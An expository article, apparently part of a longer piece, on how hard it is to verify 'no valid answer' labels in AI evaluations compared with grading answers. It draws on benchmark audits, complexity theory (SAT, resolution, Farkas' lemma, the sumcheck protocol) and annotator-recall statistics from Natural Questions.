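# Verifying that an evaluation question has no valid answer, compared with grading answers

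## What it means to say that a question has no valid answer

An evaluation is a test in which the evaluator gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output to measure success. This definition roughly follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An item is one question or task in the test, together with an answer key that records what a correct response looks like. Grading means comparing a response with the key. The grader can be a person, a short program that looks for a matching string, or a second language model (an AI system that reads and writes text).

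Most evaluation questions have an answer, but some deliberately lack one. The answer key marks these "unanswerable" or "infeasible", and a model passes only if it abstains, which means replying that nobody could answer the question as it stands. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered over 35,000 such questions. In one of their examples, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The owner has not mentioned the dog's weight, so a model that names a dose has made the weight up. A test in which every question had an answer would never penalise or reveal this habit. For the same reason, the reading test SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that its passages do not answer, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). In OSWorld, a test in which AI agents (systems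 that act through software tools) operate a Linux desktop, about 8% of the 361 tasks are also impossible by design, according to a review by the research organisation Epoch AI. Usually the instruction asks for something that the application does not support.

All of this depends on the answer key being right. If a valid answer does exist, the item has a false no-answer label, and the grader will fail a model that finds the answer and pass one that gives up.

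The problem also comes up outside tests, in scalable oversight, which refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. When such a system reports that a task is impossible, the supervisor has to judge that report without an answer key.

### One object against all of them

A question has no valid answer when every candidate answer is invalid. In symbols, let $S$ be the set of candidates and let $V(x)$ mean that $x$ is a valid answer. A question is answerable if $\exists x \in S: V(x)$, and a no-answer label means $\forall x \in S: \neg V(x)$. A checker can confirm that a given answer is valid by examining that answer alone, but confirming a no-answer label requires showing that every member of $S$ is invalid. A single valid answer refutes the label.

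A witness is one concrete object, such as an answer or a counterexample, that settles a claim when checked. A certificate of non-existence is a finite, checkable argument that rules out every candidate. It can be very short even when there are infinitely many candidates. For example, *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tests models on questions such as the square root of a negative number over the real numbers. No real number can be the answer, because the square of a real number is never negative. A no-answer label becomes hard to verify when nobody has an argument that covers all the candidates together, however many there are. Complexity theory, with its classes NP and coNP, studies when short arguments of this sort exist.

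The set $S$ is the scope of the item, and a no-answer label means nothing until someone specifies it. Over the complex numbers, for example, −1 does have a square root. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes work on some 300 reported issues with OSWorld, gives a more everyday example. An agent can "download some image", but it cannot download one in GIMP, an image editor, and some tasks did not make clear whether the download had to happen in GIMP. Scope can also include a date. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the internet, so a change to a website can make a feasible task impossible.

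Test builders routinely use witnesses. Anthropic advises them to write a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. An item with no valid answer cannot have a reference solution. Repeated failure is poor evidence that an item has no valid answer. According to Anthropic's guide, a 0% pass rate by leading models over many attempts is most often a sign of a broken task, but an impossible task, or one that is too hard for current models, would produce the same result.

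### Five claims that share a label

Du and Hu distinguish between questions that break a formal rule, questions that the given evidence does not settle, and questions with a false premise. They warn against merging these categories because the ground truth differs in each. Verifying a "no valid answer" label requires treating five claims separately.

| Meaning of the label | What would prove it wrong | What would prove it right |
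| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is not in this text | A passage in the text that answers the question | A complete and careful reading of the text |
| The answer is not in this collection, or not on the web | One document that answers the question | A check of every document, which is possible for a closed collection and hopeless for the web |
| The question is ill-posed | A fair reading on which the question is consistent, complete and free of false assumptions | The contradiction, the gap or the false assumption itself |
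| The mathematical problem has no solution | One object that meets all the conditions | A proof that covers every candidate |
| An agent cannot do the task in this environment | One run that completes the task | An argument that every available sequence of actions fails |

"Unanswerable" can mean that a particular text does not contain the answer. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, searched again for answers to 800 questions that annotators had labelled unanswerable. One was about when season 2 of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The label is true of the Wikipedia page that came with the question, which does not give the date, but it would be false if it covered the whole web, where the date can be found (September 11, 2018). The label's actual scope was narrower than a page, since annotators could also choose "unanswerable" when the information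 was scattered over several paragraphs. This is the easiest of the search-based labels to prove, because a page is short enough to read in full, but annotators still make mistakes. For a question about who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, the annotator missed the answer, Vivica A. Fox, in the document provided.

"No valid answer" can mean that the answer is missing from a particular collection or from the whole web. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) deleted the articles that answered a question from a search index, then kept the question only if none of the other top 50 passages contained the answer. A passage ranked 51st might still have contained it. But the paper also confirmed that the answer was in none of the passages the agent received, which is enough for testing how an agent reacts to a failed search. A label that covers the whole web can't be narrowed in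 this way. Asai and Choi searched dozens of pages for some questions and found no answer, which is evidence that the web has none but far from proof.

The usual asymmetry almost disappears when a question is *ill-posed*, because a checker can point to the defect. Vendrow and colleagues give a school problem in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each and a buyer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". Anyone who doubts the label can compare the two stall counts. Eight of the stalls would hold 192 cows if "twenty" is the slip, or 176 if "ten" is.

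Missing information is nearly as easy to demonstrate. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) defines a missing-premise problem as one that lacks at least one premise needed for a unique answer, so two examples with different answers are enough to show that the answer isn't unique. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg of prednisone and a 20 kg dog 100 mg, and both dogs fit everything the owner wrote. A false assumption can take slightly more work to demonstrate. In Asai and Choi's example, the question assumes that a Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but the studio moved the sixth film to 2009. To show that no film in the series came out in 2008, a checker has to go through all the release dates. This is another non-existence claim, but the list to check is very short.

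Some questions have no valid answer because they have no mathematical solution. Du and Hu's prompts include $\cot(-540^\circ)$, to which models sometimes reply 0. The expression has no value because the cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, and the sine of −540° is zero. That argument is a complete proof, but harder problems may need a very long one, or one that nobody has found yet.

A question can have no valid answer in the sense that no agent can complete the task in the given environment. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment task with the payment tool removed. Cheng, Cai and colleagues ran several agents on each original task and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This rules out the known solutions but doesn't prove that no other solution exists. Human reviewers checked 283 of the resulting tasks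 and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible.

Other builders of agent tests treat the two labels differently for this reason. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a task as feasible once an independent solver has completed it, but adds a review of the impossible version to look for unintended alternative routes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replays a recorded solution for the version that an agent should carry out. It has a model from a different family search for counterexamples only for the version that the agent should decline. XLANG Lab's experience suggests that the extra effort is justified. Its team labelled a request to customise the background in VS Code, a code editor, as infeasible without thinking of extensions, which make it possible.

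Some agent tasks have a short proof that they are impossible. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago". The agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling, although no such video can exist because YouTube dates from 2005.

### None exists, none known, no agreement

A Bengali question in Asai and Choi's sample asks for the name of the father of Abdus Sattar Khan, a Bangladeshi space researcher. The annotator found no document that gives it. Khan had a father, so a valid answer exists, and the search shows only that one annotator did not find it on the web at that time. Whether an answer is "none known" depends on who has searched and when, so the claim can become false later without anyone having made a mistake, whereas the truth of "none exists" cannot change if the scope is held fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues have a separate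 category, "answer unknown", for questions without a documented and commonly accepted answer. A model that replies "nobody knows" to such a question is right. The reply "there is no answer" makes a much stronger claim, and an answer key that accepts both replies does not test whether a model can distinguish them.

Disagreement about what counts as an answer is a separate problem, because more searching does not help resolve it. Epoch AI's two reviewers looked at an instruction to align "the first textbox" on three slides, where some of the boxes belonged to groups. One reviewer thought the instruction was too ambiguous to follow, while the other made a guess that matched the answer key. XLANG Lab mentions a request to switch off Bluetooth when Bluetooth is already unavailable, which one grader could count as a success and another as infeasible. The item's writer has to supply a rule for such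 cases, since the graders already agree on the facts about the computer.

The two problems can end up under one label. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test that reuses OSWorld tasks, leaves out the ones labelled infeasible, on the grounds that they had either ambiguous descriptions or "indirect, open-ended solutions". A task with an indirect solution can still be solved, so at least some of those labels reflected a decision about which solutions to count.

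### Grading is not free either

The claim that verifying a question has no valid answer is harder than grading answers could be wrong, because grading may also be hard. Some answers are easy to grade, such as those in BrowseComp, a web-search test mentioned in Anthropic's guide, whose questions are meant to be hard to solve but easy to verify. By contrast, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, describes open-ended items as having many possible correct responses. It recommends validating automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30% of the examples in the reading tests they examined, largely because the questions were so open that listing every acceptable response was difficult.

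Questions with no valid answer also need grading. Once the answer key is fixed, the grader only has to recognise whether the model abstained, but this can be difficult because models hedge and give partial answers. The language model that Kirichenko and colleagues used to grade abstention was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Ordinary grading can also depend on a non-existence claim. Suppose a key lists three acceptable answers and a model gives a fourth. A grader who marks it wrong because it is not on the list assumes that no valid answer lies outside the list. That claim has the same logical form as a no-answer label, and either is false if a valid answer has been overlooked. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind.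 Checking an answer directly, by running it or looking it up, avoids this problem, and verifying non-existence looks most laborious when compared with direct checking.

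## What logic and complexity theory say about proving non-existence

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the time and memory needed to solve or check a problem grow with the problem's size. Its standard example is satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem is a formula made of variables, each of which can be true or false, and clauses, which join variables or their negations with "or", as in "$x$ or not $y$". A valid answer is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes all the clauses true. A formula is satisfiable if such an assignment exists and unsatisfiable otherwise.

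NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a checker can verify in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a checker can quickly test whether a proposed assignment satisfies every clause. The class coNP contains the negations of NP questions, such as "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" A satisfying assignment is a quick witness for a "no" to that question, but a "yes" is a claim about all $2^n$ assignments of the formula's $n$ variables. If an evaluation item's answers are short and a fast program can grade them, then "this item has a valid answer" is an NP claim and a no-answer label is a coNP claim.

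In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a more familiar example of an NP problem, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but there is no obvious way to check a claim that no such group exists. A fast method for this problem, SAT, or any of tens of thousands of equivalent problems would give a fast method for all of them, so results about SAT matter even to people with no interest in formulas.

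### Four clauses, then many pigeons

Consider a formula with two variables and all four possible two-variable clauses, where $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ stand for "or", "and" and "not":

$$(x \lor y)\land(x \lor \lnot y)\land(\lnot x \lor y)\land(\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$$

Each assignment breaks exactly one clause.

| $x$ | $y$ | Clause that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| false | false | $x \lor y$ |
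| false | true | $x \lor \lnot y$ |
| true | false | $\lnot x \lor y$ |
| true | true | $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$ |

The table is a certificate of non-existence, but a table for $n$ variables has $2^n$ rows. For 100 variables that is about $10^{30}$ rows. Dias and Lima (2026) point out in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that this is far beyond any computer.

Resolution is a proof method that can sometimes avoid the table. It has one rule: from $A \lor x$ and $B \lor \lnot x$, conclude $A \lor B$. Since $x$ cannot be both true and false, at least one of $A$ and $B$ has to be true. Three applications are enough here:

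1. $x \lor y$ and $x \lor \lnot y$ give $x$.
2. $\lnot x \lor y$ and $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$ give $\lnot x$.
3. $x$ and $\lnot x$ give a contradiction.

To verify a resolution refutation, a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Every unsatisfiable formula has such a refutation, so only its length is in question.

Some unsatisfiable formulas have only very long resolution refutations. The pigeonhole formulas encode the false claim that $n+1$ pigeons can sit in $n$ holes with no two sharing. A variable $p_{ij}$ is true if pigeon $i$ sits in hole $j$. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit somewhere, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons stops that pair from sharing that hole. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this makes 110 variables and 561 clauses. A person can see by counting that the formula is unsatisfiable. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that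 the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with $n$. The theorem covers every possible resolution refutation, so a cleverer search could not find a short one.

Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole formulas have refutations of polynomial length in a proof system that can also introduce new variables as abbreviations. The abbreviations describe a rearrangement that removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon left. Now $n$ pigeons sit in $n-1$ holes, and repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole. So a true claim of non-existence can have a short proof in one system and only very long ones in another, and a failure to find a short proof may be due to the choice of system.

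### Whether NP equals coNP

Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that NP equals coNP if and only if there is a proof system that gives every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation, one a checker can verify in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, every proof system with proofs that can be checked in polynomial time has infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas whose shortest refutations outgrow any polynomial in the formula's length. Each such system would then leave some true no-answer labels without a short certificate, although any false no-answer label would have a short disproof.

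Nobody has proved that NP and coNP are equal or that they differ. If P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, equals NP, then NP also equals coNP, because a fast algorithm that answers a question also answers its opposite. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore prove that P and NP differ, and Fortnow described P versus NP as unsolved on 3 December 2026. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, note that no short certificate is known for the claim that a formula has exactly $K$ satisfying assignments, and that such certificates would imply NP = coNP.

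Recent AI-generated mathematics has not changed this. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the results brings a solution of P versus NP closer.

The statement that P differs from NP is a claim of non-existence, because it means that no efficient algorithm for SAT exists. Fortnow doubts that anyone will prove it soon, because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A commenter, Patrick, objected that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though the proof had to cover every possible arrangement of spheres. The objection seems right, but it does not show that a proof that P differs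 from NP is near.

### Problems where non-existence has a short proof

The equation $2x + 4y = 5$ has no integer solution, because $2x + 4y$ is always even and 5 is odd. This argument rules out infinitely many pairs of integers without checking each one. A similar proof exists for every system of linear equations in integers that has no solution. One can always multiply the equations by suitable fractions and add them so that the left side has only integer coefficients and the right side is not an integer. In the example, multiplying by ½ gives $x + 2y = 5/2$.

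Farkas' lemma, a theorem from the early twentieth century, provides similar certificates for linear inequalities over the real numbers. Suppose a plan requires $x \ge 2$, $y \ge 2$ and $x + 2y \le 4$. Rewrite the first two conditions as $-x \le -2$ and $-y \le -2$, then add the first, twice the second and the third. The variables cancel and what remains is $0 \le -2$, which is false. According to the lemma, the system $Ax \le b$ has no solution exactly when such multipliers exist:

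$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top} A = 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top} b < 0$$

The multipliers never need more than a polynomial number of digits, so the certificate is always short.

These two methods do not combine. Inequalities whose unknowns must be integers are as hard as SAT because they can express it. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause $x \lor \lnot y$ becomes $x + (1-y) \ge 1$. The four-clause formula becomes four inequalities, and $x = y = ½$ satisfies all of them, so Farkas' lemma cannot refute them even though they have no solution in zeros and ones. Restricting a question from real numbers to integers makes more no-answer labels true, but it can also remove the easy way to prove them.

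A contradiction between two premises is easy to exhibit, as in the school problem that mentions both ten stalls and twenty. Similarly, a formula containing the clauses $x$ and $\lnot x$ can be refuted in one step, however many other clauses it has. But some contradictions involve many premises. Removing any one of the four clauses above makes the formula satisfiable, so no two or three of them are contradictory on their own. A long word problem could also have premises that conflict only when all of them are taken together.

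If the answer space is small, a checker can test every candidate. A multiple-choice question with five options needs five checks. Twenty yes-or-no choices make 1,048,576 combinations, which a program can test quickly if each test is fast.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many researchers assumed that finding out whether a formula without helpful structure has a solution takes exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formulated this in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which a clause has at most three variables. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables in the formula.

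The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, which is what the notation $2^{o(n)}$ means. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic has formalised the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An OpenAI model found a similar algorithm independently. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

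$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for formulas with $n$ variables, $m$ clauses and at most $k$ variables per clause, where $k$ can be any fixed number.

Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments instead of searching for one. Dias and Lima explain one form of OpenAI's method with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. If the rules shared no switch, the algorithm could count the settings that satisfy each rule separately and multiply the counts. They share switch 2, so the method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, "$(1-T)$ times switch 2 plus $T$ times switch 3". At $T=1$ the second rule contains only switch 3, so the rules no longer share a switch and the count is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total varies with $T$ along the line $5 - 2T$, so the value 3 and the slope −2 at $T=1$ are enough to recover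 the true count, 5, at $T=0$. For an unsatisfiable formula the recovered count is 0, and the algorithm does not have to check every assignment to find it.

Both algorithms are deterministic, meaning that they make no random choices. A randomised algorithm held the earlier record for 3-SAT, about $1.307^n$ steps according to the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. A randomised search may miss a solution that exists, but a deterministic counting algorithm that returns zero has proved that there is none. The trace of its run is then a certificate of non-existence, which a checker can confirm step by step. Earlier deterministic algorithms also left such traces, but those were exponentially long in the worst case, while the new algorithms' traces are subexponential.

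That narrows the gap between proving existence and proving non-existence but doesn't close it. For formulas with few clauses per variable, OpenAI's bound improves to $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. A witness for a satisfiable formula with a million variables is a list of a million true-or-false values. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, the trace for an unsatisfiable formula of that size, with few clauses per variable, could have about $2^{269{,}000}$ steps, compared with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for trying every assignment.

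The actual constants are much worse. Dias and Lima traced them through OpenAI's proof and found that, for these sparse formulas, the guaranteed running time beats brute force only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found from the algorithm's parameter choices that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. So for any formula that fits in a computer, the trace of OpenAI's algorithm is a record of exhaustive search. Practical solvers instead use conflict-driven clause learning and can log their steps for a separate program to check. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat that method.

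Even in theory, the new algorithms reduce the exponent only slightly. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for formulas of length $L$ and any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis because their exponent eventually exceeds $n$ to any fixed power below 1, such as $n^{0.99}$.

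In 2016 Marco Carmosino and colleagues proposed a hypothesis about certificates themselves, a nondeterministic version of the strong form of ETH. It says that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $k$ at which no proof system lets a checker confirm every unsatisfiable formula in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. The new algorithms also refute this hypothesis. They are deterministic and work for every fixed $k$, so a checker can verify unsatisfiability in $2^{o(n)}$ steps by running one of them. This argument does not cover formulas with clauses of unlimited length, for which Brunner and colleagues list a deterministic version of the hypothesis as still open. It does not cover general Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) either. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) derives one of its lower bounds from the assumption that large circuits have certificates that can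 be checked somewhat faster than brute force.

Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the result beyond SAT. If a checker needs $t$ steps to verify a witness, a deterministic machine can find out whether any witness exists in $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. In principle this provides a subexponential certificate that no answer would pass a given grading program. But the exponent depends on the grader's running time rather than the answer's length, so the bound can be worse than brute force. If an answer has 100 bits and the grader takes 10,000 steps, trying every answer takes $2^{100} \times 10{,}000$ steps, whereas the new bound is about $2^{2{,}700}$ even with a hidden constant of 1. Fortnow similarly points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search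 for the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Letting the checker ask questions

A checker who can ask questions and toss coins needs far less than the finished certificates discussed so far. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who chooses each question at random after seeing the previous reply. The sumcheck protocol of Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan lets the verifier check how many satisfying assignments a formula has. Checking that a formula is unsatisfiable means checking that this number is zero.

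The four-clause formula is small enough to follow by hand. Both sides first turn it into a polynomial. The variable $x$ stays $x$, $\lnot x$ becomes $1-x$, and a clause "$a$ or $b$" becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the four clauses gives

$$g(x,y) = (x+y-xy)(1-y+xy)(1-x+xy)(1-xy)$$

The sum of $g$ over the four assignments is the number of satisfying assignments, which the prover claims is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 37, so only the remainder after division by 37 matters.

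In the first round the prover adds up the two values of $y$ and sends a polynomial in one variable:

$$g_1(T) = g(T,0) + g(T,1) = 2T - 2T^2$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 0$, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 3, and the prover must justify the value $g_1(3) = -12$. The prover sends $g_2(T) = g(3,T)$, and the verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = -6 - 6 = -12$. The verifier then picks a second random number, say 5, and computes $g(3,5)$ directly from the formula. The result is 28 modulo 37, and the verifier accepts if $g_2(5)$ is also 28.

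Now suppose the prover lies. Without the last clause, the formula has one satisfying assignment, with both variables true, and the correct first message is $2T - T^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A prover who still claims zero has to send a different polynomial, such as $2T - 2T^2$. The two polynomials agree only at $T = 0$, so with probability 36/37 the verifier's random number leaves the prover with a new false value to defend. In the last round the verifier computes the true value without the prover's help, so it catches the prover if the claimed value is still false. Goenka and Jhanwar show that for 3-SAT in general, with $m$ clauses and a prime $p$, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $3m/p$, which a large prime makes negligible.

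The verifier's work grows in proportion to $n + m$. The standard prover sums over all assignments, which takes exponential time. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the counting methods behind the ETH refutation reduce this to $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors, when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables.

Adi Shamir extended the method to a much larger class of questions by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier in this way that the answer is "yes". PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because PSPACE includes both NP and coNP, a checker can verify non-existence in polynomial time if it can interact with a powerful enough prover and accept a tiny chance of error. The prover must not know the random numbers in advance,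 so a written transcript may not convince somebody who doubts that they were random. Results of this kind inspired debate, a proposal for overseeing AI in which two systems argue in front of a judge.

### What the theorems assume

All these results describe how running time or proof length grows across families of problems, usually in the worst case. They do not determine how long the certificate for one item has to be. As Fortnow notes, P and NP could differ while SAT solvers still work well on the problems people care about. Conversely, the pigeonhole formulas are hard for resolution even though simple counting settles them.

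The theorems also assume that the question is stated exactly. A formula fixes both the set of candidates and the test that an answer must pass, while most questions in ordinary language fix neither. A formal proof about a translated question settles the original only if the translation is accurate, which a person may have to check. Even for the ETH refutation, Szeider checked the Lean statement that OpenAI reports as verified, and found that it expresses the intended claim, although with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

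Another assumption is that the test for a valid answer can be inspected. In sumcheck, the verifier evaluates the formula at numbers other than 0 and 1, which is impossible if the test only returns "pass" or "fail". The subexponential simulation has a similar limitation. Strassle and Subercaseaux point out that their theorem becomes false if the machines can consult certain black boxes, or even a random one. If a black box is the only source of information about which answers are valid, any candidate that nobody has submitted might pass. A human judge who cannot put the grading criteria into words is close to being such a black box.

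Finally, the definition of NP assumes that answers can be checked quickly, but much grading is slow. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad and admits giving up on fully understanding several famous proofs. Fortnow also had not verified the ETH refutation when writing about it in October. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary version that takes 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A specialist could need days to grade a proof of that length by hand, whereas anyone can verify in seconds that $2x + 4y = 5$ has no integer solution.

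A grader can easily check that a tour of 50 cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. To check that a tour is the shortest possible, the grader also has to know that no shorter one exists. Essay questions have no agreed test for a good answer, so NP and coNP don't describe claims that a good answer exists or that none does.

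## Annotation experiments on missed answers and disagreement

In most reading tests, no-answer labels come from people who searched a text and found nothing. The reliability of such a label depends on annotator recall, the share of existing answers that an annotator finds. A few dataset builders have measured recall, or something close to it, by having several people work on the same item.

### Natural Questions

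*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) paired real Google search queries of eight words or more with a Wikipedia page from the top five results for each query. An annotator first decided whether the query was a clear request for facts. If it was, the annotator looked for a "long answer", the earliest paragraph, table or list with all the information needed, and then for a short answer inside it, such as a name. If the annotator selected nothing, the item got a null label. About 50 annotators spent an average of 80 seconds per item and found a long answer for 49% of the items.

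According to Asai and Choi, the average page in this dataset has 131 paragraphs, so an annotator who read all of them in eighty seconds would have about 0.6 seconds for each.

Checking the answers that annotators gave was simple. The team drew 139 non-null annotations at random and showed four experts each question with the selected passage. The experts judged alone, then met to agree on a verdict. "Correct" meant that the passage answered the question beyond reasonable doubt, "correct (but debatable)" meant that it would satisfy one reasonable person while another could raise a reasonable doubt, and "wrong" meant that it gave no convincing evidence. Of the long answers, 59% were correct, 31% debatable and 10% wrong. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as good ones, which gives a precision (the share of given answers that are right) of 90% for long answers and 84% for short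 ones.

A null label has no passage for an expert to judge, so the team studied recall by collecting 24 more annotations for each of the 139 items. When more than 80% of the 25 annotators had found an answer, the experts had nearly always accepted it. When fewer than 20% had, the answer tended to be wrong. Between those levels, most of the disagreement came from debatable answers.

Answers that only a minority of annotators found were often good. For 17 of the 139 items, fewer than 40% of annotators gave an answer, and the experts apparently accepted 11 of those 17 answers. A footnote in the paper gives the share judged wrong as "over 35% (11/17)", but 11 out of 17 is 65%. The 35% is probably correct, because the experts judged about 14 of the 139 answers wrong and 8 of those belong to the other 122 items, which leaves 6 of the 17. The sample can't contain an answer that everybody missed,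 because an item entered it only if somebody had selected a passage.

For the test, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected five annotations per item. If at least two annotators found a long answer, a system has to return a passage that one of them chose. Otherwise it has to return null. This rule favors classifying items as answerable, since an item has an even chance of being classified that way when only 31% of annotators would find a long answer.

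A single annotator reached 80.4% precision and 67.6% recall against this key. The team also built a "super-annotator" from 20 annotations. It returned null if fewer than eight people had found an answer, and the most popular passage otherwise. This raised precision to 90.0% and recall to 84.6%.

The 67.6% only approximates the annotator recall defined above, because it compares annotators with other annotators and not with the truth. Someone who picks a good passage that none of the five chose is counted as having missed the answer, which makes the figure too low. The page on incandescent light bulbs, for example, has seven passages that mention the tungsten filament. The figure is also inflated because questions whose answers nearly everyone misses are excluded.

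Kwiatkowski and colleagues also gave null labels less weight when they trained a model to find long answers. The model minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(l_i)\,\bigl(1-\eta\,[l_i=\text{null}]\bigr)$$

where $p(l_i)$ is the probability that it gives to the annotator's label, the square bracket is 1 for a null label and 0 for any other, and $\eta$ sets the discount. Their reason was that a null label is less informative than the location of an answer. They did not argue that null labels are more often wrong, although the discount would also limit the damage from false ones.

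### How much five failed searches prove

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of items have an answer, that each annotator finds an existing answer with probability $r$, and that nobody reports an answer where there is none. If $k$ annotators search independently, they all miss an existing answer with probability $(1-r)^k$. The share of unanimous null labels that are false is then

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)^k}{\pi(1-r)^k+(1-\pi)}$$

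With $r = 0.676$, five annotators would all miss an existing answer 0.36% of the time. If half the items have no answer, about 0.4% of the unanimous null labels would be false. But Asai and Choi audited such labels in Natural Questions and found that 8% were false, about twenty times the predicted rate.

Changing the other assumptions doesn't close this gap. To get 8% from the formula, 96% of all items would need to have an answer, or annotator recall would have to be 39%. If annotators wrongly reported an answer on one empty item in ten, the predicted share would rise only to 0.6%. Some of the 8% could be debatable answers that the auditors accepted and the annotators had rejected. Correlated misses are the most plausible explanation for the rest. All five annotators see the same page, follow the same instructions and hurry in the same way, so an answer in an odd place or unexpected words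 is hard for each of them to find.

A simple model shows what this does to the value of extra annotators. Suppose nobody finds the answer to 8.6% of the answerable questions, and each annotator finds the answer to any other with a probability of 74%. Average recall is still 67.6%, but the outcome for groups is very different:

| Annotators who all find nothing | False null labels if misses are independent | False null labels if 8.6% of answers are hidden from everyone |
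| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 7.9% |

The 8.6% was chosen to fit the audit, and other patterns of difficulty would fit it too. In this model, going from five annotators to ten adds almost nothing. Five people who search the same way are about as effective as two independent ones, and a sixth person with more time or a different method would probably help more than five more people with 80 seconds each.

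Agreement statistics can't reveal this problem, because two people who miss the same answer count as agreeing. Asai and Choi report that pairs of annotators agreed on whether an item was answerable 78.9% of the time in Natural Questions and 86.9% in TyDi QA, a similar dataset in 11 languages. Pages in TyDi QA average 41 paragraphs, which may partly explain the higher figure.

### Fact-checking against Wikipedia

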